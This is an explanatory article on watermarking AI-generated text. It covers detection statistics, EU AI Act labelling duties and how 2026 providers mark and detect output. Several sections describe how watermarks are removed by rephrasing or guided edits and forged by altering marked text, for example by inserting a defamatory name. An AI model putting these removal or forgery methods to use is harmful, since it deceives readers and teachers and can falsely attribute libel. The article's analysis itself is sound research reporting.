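| Block | Probability before | Probability under this key |
|---|---|---|
| warm, calm | 0.40 | 0.04 |
| cold, sunny | 0.35 | 0.69 |
| mild, bright | 0.25 | 0.27 |

The software draws a block using the new probabilities, then draws a word from that block in proportion to the words' original probabilities. With this key, the chance of "cold" rises from 25% to 49%, and the chance of "warm" falls from 30% to 3%. Other keys have the opposite effect.

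Sander and colleagues prove that no distortion-free scheme can gain more evidence per token than the entropy it removes. A company therefore has to give up some variety in its model's answers to make them easier to detect. They also compared several schemes at equal variety, measuring the share of 200-token answers detected at a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000. SynthID-Text and textGrain both detected 89%, and TextSeal2, the team's own scheme, detected 91%. These differences are within the margin of error, so the choice of scheme seems to matter less than how much variety the company gives up.

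Green-list watermarking can reduce the quality of text because its bonus makes some words more likely at the expense of better ones. Kirchenbauer and colleagues acknowledge that a stronger watermark may distort the text.

### Text with few choices

The bound on evidence also explains why watermarks are weak in predictable text. A false positive rate of 1 in 1,000 requires roughly 10 bits of evidence. In principle, four tokens could provide that if each were a choice among eight equally likely words, worth 3 bits, but it would take about 125 tokens if each were as predictable as "Paris" after "The capital of France is", worth 0.08 bits. Real detectors need many more tokens in both cases because a practical watermark removes only part of the entropy.

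Aaronson's rule fails in the same way on predictable tokens. When the chosen token has p = 0.99, its r averages 0.503, barely above the 0.5 average in unmarked text.

Watermarks are hard to detect in short texts even when the wording can vary freely. If 65% of tokens are green, as in the example above, z equals 0.3√T, which is 2.1 for 50 tokens and 4.2 for 200. If only 56% are green, as might happen in factual text, reaching z = 4 takes about 1,100 tokens.

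A watermark has no effect where only one next word is plausible. Anthropic gives the example of "Mathematica" after "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia". Code is similar because a different token often breaks the program, although comments and arbitrary names allow some choice.

Proofreading leaves even less of a watermark. When a model corrects the grammar in a student's essay, it generates every token again, but nearly every choice is forced because it is copying. Suppose it freely chose 10 of 200 tokens and all 10 were green. If half of the other 190 were green by chance, the count would be 105 and z would be 0.7. If the model translates the essay instead, the translation carries a full watermark.

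Speculative decoding can also weaken a watermark before anyone edits the text. Companies often use this technique to save time by having a small model draft several tokens for the large one to check. Sander and colleagues found that it cut detection from 89% to 67% for textGrain and to 50% for SynthID-Text, while their own scheme still detected 89%. A version of textGrain designed for speculative decoding detected 84% but produced about 5% fewer tokens per round.

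### Why editing costs more than its share

In the green-list scheme, each token's score depends on that token and the one before it. Replacing a token therefore randomizes two scores, its own and the next token's.

Replacing 50 scattered tokens, a quarter of the total, in the passage with 130 green tokens out of 200 breaks up to 100 scores. If all 100 break, about 50 of them come out green by chance, and the 100 intact scores contribute 65 more. The total falls to 115, which halves z from 4.24 to 2.1. If the 50 tokens were a single block, only 51 scores would break and z would be about 3.2.

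Many schemes choose the green list based on more than one preceding token, partly because a one-token window produces the same list after every "the", which makes the lists easier for outsiders to learn. But edits damage the watermark more when the window is longer. If each token's score also depends on the four tokens before it, the score stays intact only if all five tokens are unchanged. After random changes to a quarter of the tokens, about 24% of the scores (0.75⁵) remain intact, and z in the same example falls to about 1.

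Long texts with strong watermarks can withstand much more editing. Kirchenbauer and colleagues consider a 1,000-token text made with the strict version, which never uses a red token. An attacker who knows the lists and changes 200 tokens in the most damaging way still leaves 600 green tokens, which gives a z-score of 6.3. The watermark's strength depends on this strict rule, which would also block "Obama" whenever it is on the red list.

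OpenAI's October 2026 figures for textGrain show the effect on a watermark meant for everyday use. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, reports the results for psychology passages, and 樊 reports those for editing. All the results use a target false positive rate of 1%.

| Passage | Editing | Watermark found |
|---|---|---|
| 200 tokens, psychology | None | About 80% |
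| 400 tokens, psychology | None | About 95% |
| 400 tokens, editing test | None | 92% |
| 400 tokens, editing test | 10% of words replaced with synonyms | 66% |
| 400 tokens, editing test | 25% of words replaced with synonyms | 17% |

The 17% therefore applies to passages of about 300 words, and shorter passages would presumably be harder to detect. Rijo reports that detection in mathematics was "substantially lower" even without editing.

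These drops are about as large as expected from the arithmetic. If the detector's z-scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, a drop in the detection rate from 92% to 17% means the average z-score fell from about 3.7 to 1.4. The edited passages therefore kept only 37% of the signal, although three-quarters of their words survived. On the same assumption, a school that wanted a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000 would detect about 74% of the unedited passages and 4% of the heavily edited ones.

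Part of the weakness may be specific to textGrain. In *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect*, Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee (2026) study texts of n tokens in which only a share n^(−p) of positions still carry the watermark and the model's uncertainty at each position is about n^(−q). They prove that Aaronson's watermark can be detected when 2p + q < 1, while detecting textGrain in its basic form requires p + q < 1/2.

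With n = 10,000 and an uncertainty of 10%, q is 0.25. Aaronson's watermark is then detectable if at least about 3% of positions carry it, and textGrain's if at least about 10% do. These numbers are only a rough guide, because the theorem concerns very long texts and ignores constant factors. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee attribute the difference to how textGrain divides up its random choices rather than to the entropy budget. They construct a toy scheme that also preserves randomness but is detectable where textGrain is not.

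### Can any watermark survive a determined rewriter?

A better design might withstand more editing, but Zhang and colleagues argued in *Watermarks in the Sand* (2023) that none can withstand a patient attacker. Their argument has three premises:

1. The attacker can judge whether a changed text is still as good a response to the prompt as the original.
2. The attacker can make small random changes that often preserve quality, and enough of these changes can lead from any good response to almost any other.
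3. The detector rarely flags good responses written without the key.

An attacker who keeps making small changes to a text, and rejects any that lower its quality, moves randomly from one good response to another. Eventually the result no longer depends on the original text. By the third premise, the detector will flag it about as rarely as it flags unmarked text. The attacker doesn't need the key or any knowledge of the scheme. Zhang and colleagues add that the attacker's tools can be weaker than the watermarked model, since judging a text is easier than writing one.

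The conclusion follows from the premises, so the dispute is about whether they hold in practice. Harel-Canada and colleagues tested the first two in *Sandcastles in the Storm* (2025). After hundreds of edits, every text still had traces of its original. The automated quality judges were right 77% of the time. The attack removed the watermark in 26% of attempts, or 10% after human reviewers checked the quality of the results.

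These numbers are good evidence that the attack was slow and unreliable with the tools used. They don't refute the theorem, which is about what happens after enough steps with a good enough judge. Text can also keep traces of the original without keeping a detectable watermark. The judges' 77% accuracy is probably the figure that will go out of date first, because the judges are AI models and have been improving. If mistakes were independent, a judge with 77% accuracy would get ten decisions in a row right only 7% of the time, while one with 99% accuracy would manage it 90% of the time.

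OpenAI's 17% is also inconclusive, because replacing a quarter of a passage's words with synonyms can easily make it read worse, and Zhang and colleagues count a watermark as removed only if the text keeps its quality.

A semantic watermark marks the meaning of sentences instead of individual tokens, which is meant to make the second premise harder to satisfy. SemStamp, one of two such schemes listed in *A Survey of Text Watermarking in the Era of Large Language Models* (2023), divides possible sentence meanings into regions. Each sentence determines which regions are allowed for the next, and the model regenerates the next sentence until its meaning falls in one of them. A paraphrase usually stays in the same region, so the watermark usually survives rewording.

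The disadvantage is that a text has far fewer sentences than tokens. Suppose half the regions are allowed and a text has ten sentences. If the text is unmarked, the probability that all ten land in allowed regions is 1 in 1,024. If rewriting moves two sentences of a marked text out of allowed regions, eight remain. An unmarked text would score eight or more about 5% of the time, which is too often for an accusation.

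How well a semantic watermark resists removal also depends on what the attacker needs to keep. Zhang and colleagues define quality as how well the text responds to the prompt, even if its meaning differs from the original. A student who wants any passable essay can let the arguments and examples change, which would remove the watermark, but someone who needs a particular false story to stay intact can change much less.

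## Who marks generated text in 2026 and what the law requires

Before 2026, the main weakness of text watermarks was that hardly any company used them. Aaronson worked out his scheme at OpenAI in autumn 2022, and his colleague Hendrik Kirchner built and tested it. By Aaronson's account, OpenAI's leaders decided against using it mostly because they feared customers would dislike the idea and switch to a model without a watermark. TechRadar's *OpenAI has an AI text detector but doesn't want to release it* reported another worry, that marking text as AI-written could hurt people who use AI for legitimate reasons, such as those who don't speak English well.

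The fear of losing customers may have been reasonable. Monash Lens' *It's not cheating, it's quiet efficiency* reports that many Claude users cancelled their subscriptions after Anthropic announced its watermark in August 2026, though "many" could mean a few hundred people or a noticeable share of the company's customers. A company that adds a watermark when its rivals don't risks losing customers, even if every company would accept a watermark that all of them had to use.

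Google watermarked the text of its Gemini models but tightly restricted who could run the detector. The watermark was therefore of little use to Aaronson's academic colleagues, who had been begging him for a way to check students' work. He mostly sends them to Pangram instead.

A law that binds every company at once can remove the risk of being the first to mark text. Aaronson had hoped California would pass one, but its AI Transparency Act covers images, video and audio but not text, which the European Union's law does cover.

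### What EU law asks of AI companies

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers, the companies that develop generative AI systems and put them on the market, to mark the systems' output in a machine-readable form. The duty took effect on 2 August 2026, but an amendment gave systems already on the market until 2 December, as the law firm Freshfields explains in *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026).

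*Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling of AI-generated content* (2026) announced the European Commission's Code of Practice, which contains the practical details, on 10 June. Signing the Code is voluntary, but Article 50 also binds companies that don't sign. Enforcement for signatories will focus on whether they follow the Code, which makes their dealings with regulators more predictable. About 190 organisations had signed by mid-August.

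Freshfields sets out the terms that matter most for text:

- Providers must watermark free-form text longer than 200 tokens. Shorter text is exempt.
- A single layer of marking is enough for free-form text, because plain text can't carry metadata. Most other content needs at least two layers.
- Providers must offer a detection tool, in principle free of charge. Those with fewer than a million monthly users may charge heavy users if the tool is expensive to run, but regulators, police, media, fact-checkers, independent researchers and civil society groups always get free and unlimited access.
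- By 2 February 2027, providers must make their watermark detectors work together, so that nobody has to try each one in turn.

*The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) reports that Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting, says watermarking lowers quality only in very short texts and that the drafters discussed the 200-token threshold with major providers. Detection is also weakest on short texts, so the exemption makes technical sense, but it excludes much of the text that people most want to check. Many phishing emails, product reviews and social media posts are shorter than 150 words.

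The law firm PLMJ says that the Code restricts less reliable detection methods, including watermark detection in free-form text, to specialists. On that reading, a company can follow the Code without opening its free text detector to the public.

### The separate duty to label published text

Watermarks are invisible to readers, but Article 50(4) requires visible labels. Since 2 August 2026, deployers, the organisations that use AI systems, have had to label AI-generated or AI-manipulated text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest. According to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg, ordinary marketing doesn't automatically count, but a public report that touches on consumer safety, public health or the economy might.

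According to Mondaq, the exception applies only if the text has gone through human review or editorial control and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. Under the final Code, a publisher must identify who is responsible and document how review works, but needn't keep a record of each review.

The two duties can produce odd results together. A magazine can publish an unlabeled article written entirely by AI if an editor has reviewed it, as Stan (2026) points out in *Claude watermark marks more than the EU AI Act asks*. The article may carry a watermark, but its readers have no detector. In an example from Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026), a press release drafted by a press officer could carry an AI signature because Claude cleaned it up.

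Stan objects that Claude watermarks text it has only proofread, which the Act exempts from marking. Proofreading leaves little of a watermark, so this problem is smaller than it sounds. The objection is stronger for heavier editing, when Claude keeps the writer's argument but replaces most of the wording.

An early draft of the Code would have made publishers label their text as "fully AI-generated" or "AI-assisted". The final version dropped this common classification, so it does not need to specify how much AI editing makes a human-written text count as AI-generated.

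### How the companies compare

Anthropic marks text from its supported models worldwide, including text that customers generate through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services. The company says it has no lasting way to limit the watermark to one region. Users can't turn the watermark off. But Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* says Claude Sonnet 4.6 may not mark text reliably when a user changes certain settings, such as temperature, which controls how random the model's choices are.

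OpenAI announced a narrower launch on 5 October 2026, saying it would watermark eligible text from ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex for users in the EU "over the coming weeks". Companies that use its models through its API can turn on the watermark anywhere in the world, but Rijo reports that it is off by default and available only for some models. Unlike an essay from a current Claude model, one that ChatGPT writes for a student in Boston therefore has no watermark by default.

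Because OpenAI's watermark is opt-in, its customers also have to do more of the legal work. A company that sells its own writing assistant in the EU may be a provider under Article 50, and it has to decide whether to turn OpenAI's watermark on. Anthropic's customers get a watermark whether or not they ask for it, but Anthropic tells them to work out for themselves what the law requires of their products.

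Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI lets the public use its text detector. Anthropic's is in private preview for regulators, police, media, fact-checkers, independent researchers, educational organisations and EU civil society groups, as well as businesses that must check their own Claude output. OpenAI approves researchers and expert organisations case by case. Its detector reports only whether it found an OpenAI watermark, and doesn't identify the user or reveal the conversation. OpenAI has public tools for checking images and audio, but its *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* describes text watermarking and detection as early technologies with significant limitations.

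Google signed the Code in July. In *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency*, Massin (2026) pointed to SynthID as part of Google's work on transparency. InfoQ (2026) reports that Google has also released its text watermarking code for others to use. Meta also signed, and its researchers list TextSeal, a scheme developed at Meta, among those in production systems. This suggests that Meta marks at least some of its text. The European Commission also lists Microsoft and the French company Mistral as signatories, but signing does not prove that a company has done what it promised.

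On 2 December, the day the transition period ended, Byrne (2026) reported in *Despite the EU AI Act's watermarking rule, AI firms struggle to recognise* that Aaronson was "gratified" by the law but "disappointed" that the public had no effective detection tools. In August he had understood that anyone would be able to check for Anthropic's watermark.

### Open-weight models and rules outside the EU

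Anyone can download and run an open-weight model. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google apply their watermarks in the software that draws each token, without changing the model's weights. Whoever runs an open-weight model therefore decides whether to watermark its text. Researchers have tried training a watermark into the weights, but the final Code softened its requirements for model-level marking.

When many companies host one of these models for customers, their watermarks can be hard to check. In *AI watermarking has a decentralisation problem*, Hof (2026) imagines a hundred companies that all offer the same model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek and add a watermark to comply with the AI Act. Each company has its own key, so a reader would have to try a hundred detectors to check a suspicious post.

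Checking each text with 100 different watermark detectors would produce many false accusations. If each detector wrongly flags 1% of human texts, and their errors are independent, 63% of human texts will set off at least one. To keep the combined false positive rate at 1%, each detector would need a rate of about 1 in 10,000, which would make it miss more watermarked text.

The Code's interoperability rule is meant to spare people from searching for the right detector. Providers can comply with a standard interface that sends each query to the right detector, a public "signpost" in the content that names the detector to use, a detector that several providers share, or something equally effective. A signpost would avoid the extra false positives that come from trying many detectors, but it is hard to attach one to plain text that people copy and paste. A shared detector that tests every key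 would still need the stricter threshold to limit false positives.

None of the prominent AI providers that the Commission names as signatories is Chinese. China's own labelling rules, in force since 1 September 2025, require visible labels on text from services such as chatbots and hidden labels in the metadata of generated files. They encourage digital watermarks but don't require them. Someone who copies a chatbot's answer into a new document can leave out the visible label, and the file's metadata isn't copied with the text. The rules apply to services in China, so they don't cover text from a Chinese model that someone runs on a computer in Europe.

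California's law goes further than the EU's Code in one respect, requiring large providers to give the public a free detection tool, though only for images, video and audio.

### Whether the public should have detectors

Teachers want a detector that doesn't depend on guessing from style. Readers could use one to check a suspicious article, and so could the growing number of people who receive messages from AI agents acting for someone else. The usual argument against a public detector is that it would help people deceive others by removing or forging watermarks. Removal means changing machine text until the detector no longer finds the watermark. Forgery, also called spoofing, means making a watermark appear in text that the company's model didn't write.

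An attacker can carry out a simple forgery without a detector by changing a few words in text that a model wrote, for example by inserting a person's name to make a sentence defamatory. The text still tests positive, so the company's model appears to have written the libel. Making a watermark more resistant to editing makes this forgery easier, because the watermark also survives the attacker's changes.

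In October 2026, Milis, Sander and colleagues measured in *Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?* how much a detector adds to what attackers can already do. They used a small open model to write watermarked answers to 1,000 questions and tried to remove the watermark. For forgery, they tried to add it to human answers to similar questions. The detector's target false positive rate was 1 in 1,000. These are the results for a version of TextSeal with all of its keys exposed through the detector:

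| What the detector reveals | Removed by rephrasing | Removed by changing 10% of words | Forged by changing 10% of words |
|---|---|---|---|
| No detector available | 82% | 7% | 0.1% |
| Yes or no | 93% | 8% | 0.1% |
| A score for every token | 99.5% | 98% | 48% |

Publishing token scores is dangerous because an attacker can see which words to replace and which replacements to choose. Publishing one overall score is nearly as dangerous, because the attacker can change one word, see how the score changes, and work out what that word contributed.

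A yes-or-no answer helps an attacker much less. The attacker learns when to stop rephrasing, which raises the rate of watermark removal from 82% to 93% and leaves the text slightly less altered. But rephrasing already works most of the time without a detector, so keeping the detector secret gives little protection. An attacker could still forge a watermark by submitting different unmarked versions of a text until the detector wrongly flags one. This would take about 1,000 attempts on average at the study's false positive rate, but 100 at the 1% rate OpenAI uses to report its results. A company could make forgery harder by limiting queries.

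Milis and colleagues also propose a compromise in which the model uses two keys, choosing one at random for each token. The company releases a detector for the first key and keeps the second private. The two keys should give about equally strong signals in genuine text. An attacker who uses the public detector changes the public signal more than the private one, so the company can test for the imbalance.

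This test catches crude forgeries better than careful ones. The most successful attacker in the study saw token scores for the public half, changed up to 20% of the words in each human answer, and stopped before the imbalance became too large. The public detector accepted almost all of these forgeries, and 45% also passed both private checks. Even when the private checks work, they help a falsely accused person only if someone asks the company to run them. The study therefore supports a public detector that gives only a yes-or-no result more than one that shows its scores.

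Another reason OpenAI keeps its detector off the public web is that it could miss watermarks or wrongly flag human text. At a 1% false positive rate, checking a million human-written texts would wrongly flag about 10,000 of them. Still, withholding the detector doesn't prevent accusations. Teachers who can't check for a watermark use commercial detectors instead, whose false positive rates may differ between groups of writers.

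### What a positive or negative result proves

If a student writes an essay in Korean and has Claude translate it, a positive watermark result would be correct, even though all the thinking was the student's. Anthropic says that a watermark can't distinguish text Claude wrote from text it heavily edited.

A positive result is therefore good evidence that Claude processed the text, if the false positive rate is low and forgery is unlikely. It can't show that the student broke a rule, unless the rule forbids any use of a model. To establish that, the teacher would need to see the Korean draft or talk to the student. The result also doesn't show that all of the text came from Claude, since someone may have combined a marked passage with other writing.

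A negative result proves less, because generated text may carry no detectable watermark. If a student generates a whole essay with an open-weight model that adds no watermark, every company's detector will correctly return a negative result. The same is true of ChatGPT text from outside the EU unless someone switched the watermark on. Claude's text can also test negative if it is short, heavily edited or from an older model.

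A negative result from a watermark detector may do little to change the chance that a machine wrote an essay, as this example with invented numbers shows. Of 1,000 essays, people wrote 900, Claude wrote 60 with a watermark, and an unmarked open-weight model wrote 40. A detector for Claude's watermark finds 80% of the marked essays and wrongly flags 1% of the others. About 943 essays test negative, and machines wrote 52 of them. A negative result therefore lowers the chance that a machine wrote an essay from 10% to about 5.5%. If the students who used Claude switch to the open-weight model, a negative result leaves the chance at 10%.
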